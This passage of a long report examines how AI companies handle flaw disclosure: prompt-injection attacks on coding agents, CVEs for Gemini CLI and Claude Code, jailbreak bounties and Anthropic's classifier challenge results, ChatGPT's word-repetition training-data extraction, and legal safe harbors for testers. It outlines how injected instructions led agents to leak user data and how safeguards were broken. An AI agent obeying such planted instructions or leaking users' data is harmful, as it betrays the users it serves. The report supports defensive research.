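The argument is weak for the Copilot log. A description of the trick couldn't help an attacker once the fix had reached everyone, and Bargury had already described the problem publicly before then. Customers could also have acted on a notice. For example, a company that had cleared an employee because the log showed no suspicious access might want to look again. A helpful notice could list the affected period and suggest searches of other logs that might fill part of the gap, as Datadog's post about Copilot Studio does. For some Copilot customers the missing details were perhaps gone for good, and a notice would have worried them without offering a remedy, but they would at least have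 known not to treat a missing entry as proof that no access had occurred.

Users of the coding agents had more to do. Many projects pin a tool to an exact version so that an unexpected update can't break anything. A project that pinned Anthropic's or Google's agent would keep the old version until someone had a reason to change it, and a scanner could not flag that version without a CVE or advisory. This did not apply to GitHub's agent, because GitHub controls the protections around it, but its users could still have searched old issues for hidden text, as Guan recommends.

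Fear of helping attackers is a better reason for caution with the agents than with Copilot's log, because the agents' repairs were partial and a full description might help someone build a version of the attack that still worked. But a notice could leave out the attack text and still tell owners to update, keep the agent away from strangers' contributions and remove any credentials it doesn't need. Anthropic added security advice to its documentation, but people who had set up the tool months earlier had little reason to reread it. They received no direct warning in the roughly five months between Anthropic's payment and Guan's post.

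A CVE alone might have misled some users. Scanners usually treat versions before the fix as vulnerable and later ones as safe, but a reworded malicious instruction could still work on the updated agents. The Next Web blamed the silence partly on the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. CVE numbering is awkward for a weakness with no complete fix, but a vendor can still publish an ordinary advisory saying that the update reduces the danger without removing it.

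### CVEs for later agent flaws

Google published an advisory about a different flaw in Gemini CLI on April 24, nine days after Guan's post. When the tool ran unattended, it trusted the settings in whatever project folder it was working on. A stranger who could place a settings file there could run commands on the machine before the tool's sandbox started. Google gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0 and warned that some users would have to review their setup, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI CI RCE* (2026).

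The advisory had no CVE until CVE-2026-12537 appeared two months later, on June 24, according to Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). A company that relied on CVEs alone would have missed the warning during those two months. CISA had recorded no exploitation as of June 24, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026).

A flaw's severity rating can also depend on the version of CVSS used. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists the flaw as critical, at 10.0, under the current version, but only as high, at 7.8, under the previous one. A vendor that published only critical flaws could report this one or leave it out, depending on which version it used.

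Anthropic published an advisory on June 13 for CVE-2026-54316, a flaw in Claude Code that a researcher from the security company Novee had reported, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316*. Claude Code could fetch pages from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, without asking the user. An attacker who got instructions into something Claude Code read could make it request certain files there, which would encode the user's data in the site's download counts. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists the severity as medium.

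This is some evidence of a change at Anthropic. The attack begins with prompt injection, and the CVE names the product people use, unlike the CVE for the sandbox library. But Anthropic's products had received CVEs before Guan's post, including three for its Git MCP server.

The June flaws were also easier to announce. In each, the programmers had made a specific mistake, either trusting a folder or approving a whole website, and could correct it in a numbered version. Comment and Control could not be fixed as neatly. This difference seems to explain what users heard about better than severity does, since Anthropic issued an advisory and a CVE for a medium-severity flaw but responded to one it had rated 9.4 by changing the documentation.

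## What AI companies' bug bounties pay for and what they keep private

Guan's three bounties for Comment and Control came to less than $2,000. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 and OpenAI $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets dangerous biological information out of a model. Both companies require anyone looking for one to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders learn what the testers found only if the company publishes it. Anthropic ran a similar test in public in February 2025.

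### Anthropic's public challenge

Anthropic wanted to test Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what users send to a model and what it writes back. The classifiers learn from examples based on a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Invited testers had tried a prototype first, in a private bounty with rewards of up to $15,000. The August 2024 announcement, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, covered hacking as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in the test needed a single method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 active participants found one, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic says they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, while a paper with the same title by Sharma,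 Tong and colleagues (2025) estimates 4,720 hours, with a likely range of 3,242 to 7,417. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic put an improved version online to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited anyone to try to get past it. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Another copy of Claude graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. On February 5, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

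The safeguard held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four entrants passed all eight levels. Valen Tagliabue was the first. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova had the only method that Anthropic judged to be universal. Hunter Senft-Grupp's method was a borderline case, because it needed parts of the answer to the last question as input and substantial changes for some of the other questions. The fourth entrant was Andres Aldana. Anthropic paid extra prizes to the two entrants who had missed the advertised ones, which brought the total to $55,000.

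Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The prize money averages about $15 an hour, though nearly everyone earned nothing. More people may have tried, since Anthropic's chart shows exactly 339 people passing the first level.

Anthropic named the winners but described the successful methods only in general terms: codes and ciphers, role-play, harmless words in place of dangerous ones, and prompt injection. HackerOne, the bounty platform that helped run the contest, gives the same list in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic also reported that its own grader had refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and 10 percent on the fourth question. Rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26 percent of submissions.

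Anthropic considered the contest easier than real misuse. Participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally investigate suspicious users and update its defenses. Both points are fair, but a real attacker can take longer than a week.

### What private testers found at Anthropic

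The next round, in May 2025, was private again and paid up to $25,000. That July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared seven AI companies and found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google's program excluded jailbreaks, and Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security issues.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now accepts reports all year from approved applicants. They get a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with its classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are. It decides what qualifies by its "sole criteria and discretion".

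Participants in Anthropic's program may say that it exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's permission to describe any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or to reveal the questions, details of the classifiers or the names of other participants. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit.

Anthropic has published some results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how four versions of the safeguard fared against bounty hunters, who were offered top rewards of between $25,000 and $35,000. The paper classed a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

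| Version of the safeguard | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap first screen, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| The system prepared for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but it is based on few jailbreaks. If the last version were no stronger than the first, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a one in nine chance of producing one or none. The tests also changed. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before the last two rounds, gave testers more help and shifted the rewards toward universal jailbreaks. The extra help and better incentives should have made the last two versions easier to break, which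 counts in their favor.

The bounty found no universal jailbreak for the third version, but a footnote reports that experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Even a well-paid bounty with hundreds of thousands of queries can miss what a few determined specialists find, and a safeguard against weapons most needs to stop such specialists.

### OpenAI's biology program

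OpenAI used to argue that bounties were unsuited to jailbreaks. In its 2024 security bounty rules, it wrote that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and asked people to report them through a form instead, normally without pay.

OpenAI later ran private bounties for jailbreaks that got biological information out of its models. The one for GPT-5.5 offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five test questions. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the program ongoing, extended it to GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000. It may pay smaller amounts for partial successes. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement.

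In the announcement, OpenAI didn't mention whether anyone had won the $25,000, how many people had tried or how long they had spent. It may have doubled the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted more people to try, or because someone had succeeded and it wanted to find the next jailbreak before a criminal did. Outsiders can't tell which, although the second would be much more worrying.

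### OpenAI's public bounties for safety and security

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems on March 25. It covers three kinds of flaw that may not count as security vulnerabilities:

- An AI agent takes a harmful action or leaks a user's sensitive information, for example because of prompt injection.
- A model reveals OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about its reasoning.
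- Someone gets around OpenAI's account controls, for example by evading a ban.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its AI safety bug bounty and refers interested researchers to its private programs. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them. The highest reward at launch was $7,500, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

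A prompt injection has to work at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's bounty. The tester who found the flaw in Clerk would have met that standard, with 14 successes in 20 attempts. The rule spares OpenAI's staff from investigating accidental results, but the threshold is too high for attacks that are easy to repeat. An attack that works one time in ten has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 messages.

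OpenAI's security bounty is older and larger. In its first days in April 2023, the program confirmed 14 vulnerabilities and paid an average of $1,287.50 (Fortune, 2023, citing the platform Bugcrowd). OpenAI raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward again, to $172,000 with bonuses, but the maximum before bonuses stayed at $100,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The larger change was in more ordinary rewards, where the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. Finders get more for a well-documented report and for a record of past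 successes. OpenAI also promised to make up the difference for bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days.

People who find security flaws can also expect to publish sooner than those who find jailbreaks. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, they had to wait for the company's permission, which it aimed to give within 90 days of the report. Its current policy on CVEs has no such target, but OpenAI promises to agree on a publication schedule with the finder once it has a fix or an adequate workaround. Neither Anthropic's terms for its jailbreak bounty nor OpenAI's announcement of the biology program specifies when a finder may publish.

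### Who can check the private programs?

The case for secrecy is that a working universal jailbreak is dangerous. Unlike a repaired login flaw, a published jailbreak may keep working, including on other companies' models. Anthropic worries about jailbreaks on the most harmful subjects, where a leak could help someone build a weapon. It also makes sense to keep the questions secret, because a list of the most useful questions about making a bioweapon would be a rough guide to making one.

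Critics object that outsiders cannot judge what the testers found or what the company refused to pay for. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument about OpenAI's public safety bounty. At the time, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the program's minimum. The most likely explanation for these figures, according to the essay, was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But too few people may have known about the program, or OpenAI may have rejected reports to save money, and outsiders had no way to find out.

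Some of the essay's details need correcting. It says the program started in July 2025, but OpenAI launched it publicly in March 2026. The essay was probably written before July 9, since it describes the biology reward as $25,000. OpenAI would then have made the six payments in less than four months rather than about a year. The essay also applies the 50 percent rule to every report, while OpenAI's announcement applies it only to prompt injection.

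The $250 average is probably accurate, but it doesn't seem to cover all six rewards. A few days after the launch, Bugcrowd showed two rewards averaging $500, according to Quinn. If all six had averaged $250, the other four would have averaged $125, which is below the minimum. The first two had probably dropped out of the three-month period the average covers. If so, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total, which is still a small amount for a company that offered up to $7,500 per flaw. The corrections therefore only weaken the critics' complaint.

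The companies could answer much of this criticism without publishing any jailbreaks. Each company could report how many people took part, how long they spent, how many reports it accepted and why it rejected the rest. Anthropic has already published the first two figures for its public challenge, and counts of successful jailbreaks for its private tests. Those counts were of very little use to attackers. The essay also asks for real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the dangerous details removed. These would help people judge whether a company pays fairly, though for universal jailbreaks it may be hard to remove enough detail and still explain the decision.

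Rejected reports are the hardest part to check. A participant in Anthropic's program who thinks the company wrongly refused to pay can't publish the jailbreak as proof. Letting an outside expert who has signed the same agreement review such disputes would be reasonable. Anthropic already lets outsiders test its safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues thank British and American government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system.

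### The flood of AI-written reports

Bounty programs developed when finding a flaw and writing a clear report took a skilled person a lot of time. In 2026 AI models could do much of this work. Many of the resulting reports described real flaws, but others described attacks that didn't work, and a vendor's staff had to read each report to tell which it was.

The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* describes how Apple, Microsoft and Google responded in the same week. Apple limited how many reports a researcher could file through its security website because AI-assisted finds had overwhelmed its reviewers and were crowding out reports from people. It also imposed a 30-day wait, and anyone who wanted to file more had to make a special request.

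Apple's limit soon blocked a report of a serious flaw. The security company Bynario had reached the limit, after filing 50 bugs in three weeks, when it found a flaw in macOS that let a remote attacker run commands with full control of the computer. Bynario wrote that it couldn't report the flaw quickly. Apple then contacted the company directly and fixed the flaw. The limit was meant to reduce reports of bugs found with AI, and Bynario had used AI to find this one.

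A limit on how many reports each person can submit is easy to enforce, but it restricts people with many good reports as much as those who send worthless ones. It also delays useful reports while attackers with the same tools may be finding the same flaws.

GitHub tried to filter by quality. In May 2026 GitHub said it would require a working demonstration of real harm with every report, and would send branded merchandise instead of money for minor findings that led to a fix but posed no significant risk. It welcomed AI tools as long as a person had checked the result. In July it went further, as GitHub (2026) explained. Newcomers can send up to four reports before they need a good enough record on HackerOne to continue. The company also cut its public rewards and set up a better-paid program by invitation:

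| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher can qualify for the invitation-only program with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. A talented newcomer could therefore qualify within the first four reports, so GitHub's limit is more generous than it looks.

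Requiring a working demonstration is probably the best of these filters, because a reviewer can run one much faster than they can read a long theoretical argument. But this requirement favors people with access to strong models, and independent researchers can have trouble getting that access for this kind of work.

In its May announcement, GitHub also narrowed what it would pay for in AI products. It now generally treats prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the AI tool the harmful content, but it still wants reports of ways around its security controls. Guan's attack on Copilot Agent is hard to classify under these rules, because someone had to assign the malicious issue to the agent, but the attack then got past three of GitHub's own protections.

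Google's Android and Chrome bounty programs now pay the most for difficult, original exploits that AI can't yet produce, and less for routine ones. Google is ending bonuses for techniques that it says "AI has made almost routine", and it asks for a short working example instead of a long report. SecurityWeek also reported that Google had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software.

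Paying less for flaws that are easy to find makes sense if bounties reward skill, but the price is a poor measure of how dangerous a flaw is. An attacker is likely to soon find a flaw that any good model can find. A company that pays outsiders less for such flaws should be using AI to find them itself. OpenAI appears to be doing this. Its engineers use its models to find vulnerabilities and test fixes, and in November it announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would join its staff in using the models to test its defenses.

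Microsoft paid over $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million to 344 researchers the year before. It attributed the increase to the growing use of AI in security research, but part of the increase came from Microsoft widening its definition of a qualifying bug halfway through the year. The average payment per researcher fell from about $49,000 to about $36,000.

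HackerOne expects companies to keep paying bounties despite the flood of reports. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Kara Sprague, as saying that payments to researchers rose 26 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. She thinks routine findings will earn less and researchers will move to flaws that require an understanding of how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. HackerOne makes its money from bounties, so Sprague has an incentive to be optimistic, but rising payments at both HackerOne and Microsoft suggest that companies still find outside reports worth paying for.

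### What a bounty total can show

Companies pay bounties for reports they consider valid, so the number of rewards gives a minimum for how many flaws outsiders found. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI's program had rewarded 409 security vulnerabilities by March 2026. As far as anyone knows, the people who reported them didn't exploit or sell them first.

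Whether 409 is a good or a bad number is much harder to judge. The number can be high because a product has more flaws, more people are looking, or the company has widened the scope, as Microsoft did, and it can be low because the product is safer, the company's own staff found the flaws first, few people knew about the program, or the company rejected most reports. These figures include jailbreaks only if the program accepts them.

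The maximum reward is even less informative, because very few people receive it. OpenAI's top security reward rose fivefold between 2023 and early 2026, but the average payout fell from $1,287.50 in the first days of the program to $590.95 in the three months before late March 2026. Early finders may have found the most valuable flaws first, and an average from 14 reports is unreliable. Either way, the $100,000 maximum was far more than most finders earned.

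Readers can judge a safeguard much better if the company also publishes how hard people tried to break it. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people together took about 3,700 hours to find one universal jailbreak, under conditions that Anthropic described in some detail. Anthropic's $55,000 figure is therefore more useful for judging its product than Microsoft's $20 million figure.

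## Outside testers and the rules that protect or deter them

Bug bounties cover people who test a product under its vendor's rules, but researchers without such an arrangement find many flaws. In 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word endlessly, would eventually stop repeating it and print pieces of its training text, some of which contained strangers' contact details.

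### How ChatGPT came to recite its training data

A chatbot is trained in two main stages. It first learns to continue text from the internet, and memorizes some of it. Further training teaches it to answer like an assistant, which hides the memorized text without deleting it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that after repeating a word a few hundred times, ChatGPT sometimes stopped answering like an assistant and went back to producing internet-style text. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small part was copied word for word from its training data.

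To prove the copying, the team combined four public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte library and searched it for matches with the model's output. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, twice the longest overlap they had found between unrelated news articles. For $200 in usage fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages from the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The longest was over 4,000 characters, and the passages included paragraphs from novels, computer code and personal information about dozens of people. The team estimated that someone with a larger budget could extract about a gigabyte.

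Earlier testing methods would have missed all this. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02 percent of ChatGPT's output matched the library, which made the model look safer than any other the team had tested. The new attack raised the rate about 150-fold.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's own account, gives the dates. Milad Nasr noticed the odd behavior on July 11 while working on something else. On July 31 the team realized that the output was training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30, discussed the attack with the company, and published on November 28, after the usual 90 days. In early August other people had independently found the same trick without realizing that the output was training data. At least one had described it on Twitter, so the trick was already public when the 90 days began.

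OpenAI began to filter out requests of this kind. The team had warned that such a filter would stop one exploit but leave the vulnerability, because the model would still have memorized the text. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) describe a gap in the filter that their team at Dropbox reported on January 24, 2024. OpenAI closed the gap within five days and let them publish in March. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the original research, describes two attacks instead of one.

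OpenAI seems to have treated both groups well, but ChatGPT gave ordinary users a different impression. Soon after the 2023 paper appeared, ChatGPT began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms, as 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported. The written terms didn't explicitly forbid such requests, according to Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation*. Anyone checking whether the fix worked had to send a similar request. Dropbox was a business customer with a security team and presumably lawyers, but a student with a personal account might reasonably have stopped at the warning.

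### What US law forbids

The main American law on computer misuse is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986. It applies to people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Courts and commentators had long worried that prosecutors might use it against ethical hackers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Limits Application of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*.

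In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court narrowed the ban on unauthorized access. It held that people who are allowed to see certain data don't break the ban by looking at it for a forbidden purpose, as The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) explains. This probably helps people who test chatbots. Someone who asks a model for dangerous advice from their own account may be breaking the company's rules, but they are allowed to use the model. Someone who breaks into another company's copy of Clerk and opens the salary file does not have this defense.

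In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn mainly to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if they call it research. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the act.

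The department also said that breaking a website's terms of service is not enough on its own for a federal charge. Its examples include embellishing a dating profile and checking sports scores at work.

The policy is only an instruction to federal prosecutors. It replaced a 2014 policy, and a later administration can replace it too. It doesn't stop a company from suing a tester, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, adds that states have their own anti-hacking laws, some broader than the federal one.

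The policy also leaves a gap for AI, because it covers research into a "security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who measures whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women is looking for neither. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and had not received it by January 2026. Research like this usually needs only an ordinary account, so the gap may matter less in criminal cases than when a company decides whether to ban or sue a researcher.

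Copyright law creates another risk because it restricts bypassing technical protections. In 2024, researchers asked the US Copyright Office to exempt work on AI safety, and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported the request. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) backed the exemption but warned that it would not be enough, since researchers could still face claims under other laws.

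New state laws may not help either. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for ethical hackers, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). All ten regulate AI developers, and none includes a safe harbor for security research done with AI. Michigan's bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". That duty would give them another reason to block requests that look like attacks, including those from defenders.

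### Two European laws

European lawmakers have focused on preparing companies to receive reports. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to set up a process for coordinated disclosure, and the Cyber Resilience Act places a similar duty on software makers.

These duties help because a tester can't report a flaw to a company with no channel for reports. But a duty to receive reports doesn't include a promise not to sue the person who sends one. The two laws also grew out of ordinary security, so a company could have a good process for handling vulnerabilities and still turn away a report about a chatbot's harmful advice.

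### Losing an account

Most people who test AI models are much more likely to be banned than prosecuted. Klyman and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that leading companies' terms of service prohibit research into safety and trustworthiness, and so in effect threaten anyone who does it with a ban or a lawsuit. Almost a year earlier, several of the same companies had promised the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

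Some of the prohibitions come from broad wording. Longpre and Appel note that terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". The 2023 team sent ChatGPT bulk automated requests to find out what was inside it, and a hostile lawyer could have applied either phrase to that.

Companies have closed researchers' accounts, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Researchers also worry that embarrassing a company will keep them from getting a job there later. People at well-known laboratories have less to fear, because companies give some of them explicit permission. Klyman and colleagues observe that much of the published research comes from groups with direct connections to the companies they study, an arrangement poorly suited to independent criticism.

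In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor for independent AI testing. OpenAI had already widened its own safe harbor to include "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal behind the letter, according to the Knight Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Meta and Anthropic protected only traditional security research at that time. They also kept "final and sole discretion" over whether someone had acted in good faith, so testers could not rely on that protection if the company disliked their findings.

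Companies have reason to be careful, because the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 said they were testing defenses, and a broad safe harbor might have given them a better cover story. Klyman and colleagues answer that a safe harbor protects only research done under strict rules, and that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. The first argument is persuasive for lawsuits, because a court can examine afterward what someone did, but it is weaker for account bans, because a company has to decide within hours whether a suspicious user is a researcher or an attacker. A fair compromise would let the company suspend the account at once but require it to hear an appeal quickly and restore the account of anyone who had followed the rules.

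Several companies told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until a government made them.

### What 264 vendors were willing to hear about

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, measured how many AI vendors invite reports. They took 264 companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner and looked for each one's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They read the 168 policies they found, some of which were little more than an email address. For the 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws, they collected older versions of the policies to see what had changed.

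Researchers found no reporting channel at 96 vendors, or 36 percent. Only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Forty percent of all the vendors ran a bug bounty, and another 16 percent accepted reports under a formal policy without paying for them.

Vendors were much more willing to accept some flaws than others:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
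|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| False statements by a model | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages for prompt injection and jailbreaking come from 14 and 11 mentions, so two or three vendors could shift either one substantially. The overall pattern is more reliable. Vendors nearly always accept flaws they can describe as security breaches, but often refuse those they can describe only as bad model behavior.

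Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups:

- **Proactive (46 vendors):** These vendors tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight, which include OpenAI and GitHub, send AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.
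- **Silent (115 vendors):** These vendors accept reports but their policies don't mention AI flaws.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors):** Seven of these vendors refuse reports about AI. The other 96 are the ones with no channel at all.

"Restrictive" is a harsh name for the last group, because 93 percent of it consists of companies, many of them probably young, that may never have thought about the question. A company may also fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor's policy didn't, yet the company had fixed a vulnerability that let an attacker run commands through prompt injection.

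The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They couldn't see private programs or internal testing. Gartner's lists favor larger companies, so small vendors could well be doing worse. The data end in August 2025, before OpenAI began to pay for some safety reports. The study also examined what vendors had written, not how vendors handled reports like Comment and Control.

Legal protection was also uncommon, with about a fifth of all 264 vendors offering some form of safe harbor. About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included it, compared with 18 percent of those that didn't. Some of these promises may cover only traditional security research.

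### Why vendors keep the scope narrow

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors said the flaws had no demonstrated impact on security, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said the results were hard to reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not fix the flaw directly. Google gave two reasons for excluding jailbreaks, that they affect only the user's own session and that preventing them completely may be infeasible.

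Google's first point is reasonable when a user tricks a chatbot into telling rude jokes, but not when the answer helps that user hurt someone else. It would also have been a bad reason to reject the 2023 finding, because the attack ran entirely in the testers' own sessions but revealed other people's phone numbers.

If a flaw is hard to reproduce, the vendor has reason to ask for a better report, with a success rate like the one Clerk's tester gave. If a flaw has no direct fix, the vendor has a stronger objection to paying for each report, since it could pay for a thousand versions of the same weakness. But that doesn't justify refusing to accept the reports.

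The exclusions cover many of the AI problems that become public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the AI incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors in their study, but only 5 percent of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news stories, which probably exaggerates their share, because a chatbot's offensive answer is easier to report on than data theft. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least collect such reports and track the trends, but don't ask vendors to pay for them. That seems sensible, and it would cost much less than a bounty.

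### A shared form and a coordination center

The most complete proposal for reform is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which 34 authors from AI research, law, security and policy published in March 2025. Longpre and Appel summarize its three main parts.

The first proposal is a standard report that anyone who finds a flaw could send to any company. It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy the flaw violates and include tags to help the recipient decide what is urgent. The second is a set of changes at AI companies, including bounties for a wider range of flaws and a commitment not to sue testers unless there is evidence that they broke the rules. That commitment would shift the burden of proof from the tester to the company. The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every company affected and decide how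 long to wait before telling the public.

The center is meant for flaws that several models share. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), co-author Shayne Longpre said that people now either email a developer privately and may never hear what happened, or denounce the company on social media. Neither method reliably gets the flaw fixed, and a private email to one developer doesn't help others whose models have the same flaw.

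The authors also want governments to require companies to offer safe harbors, and public agencies to favor AI systems that outsiders have tested, according to Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute. Given what companies told Klyman and colleagues about waiting until they are compelled to act, the legal requirement may matter most.

A center would create its own risks. Attackers would want to steal its collection of unfixed flaws, and each additional company it told would make a leak more likely, as the PHP embargo showed. The center would also have to decide which flaws to keep secret. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to make this distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It generally tells the developer first about a security vulnerability, which it defines partly by whether a feasible technical fix exists, and it treats most bad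 behavior by models as a separate category. Yet it counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities because they are so dangerous, although they may have no complete fix. The exception is sensible, but it suggests that severity must also be considered when the definition would misclassify a flaw.

### HackerOne's promise to AI testers

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies using its platform can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action against the researcher, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorized work. These commitments cover only AI systems the company owns or controls. If a company builds its chatbot on another developer's model, it can't make promises for that developer,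 who could still ban the tester.

Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it can't withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. If the company and the researcher can't agree, they should look to accepted practice in the field. The guide doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute, though, so a company could still insist on its own view.

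The safe harbor also leaves each program's scope unchanged. A tester could be protected when studying jailbreaks even if the company declines to pay for the results. That is still an improvement, since a researcher who wants to publish may care more about avoiding a lawsuit than earning a reward.

It is unclear who has adopted the AI safe harbor. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch. Its announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers haven't necessarily adopted the safe harbor. Each program that adopts it gets a badge on its page, but there appears to be no public list or count of adopters.

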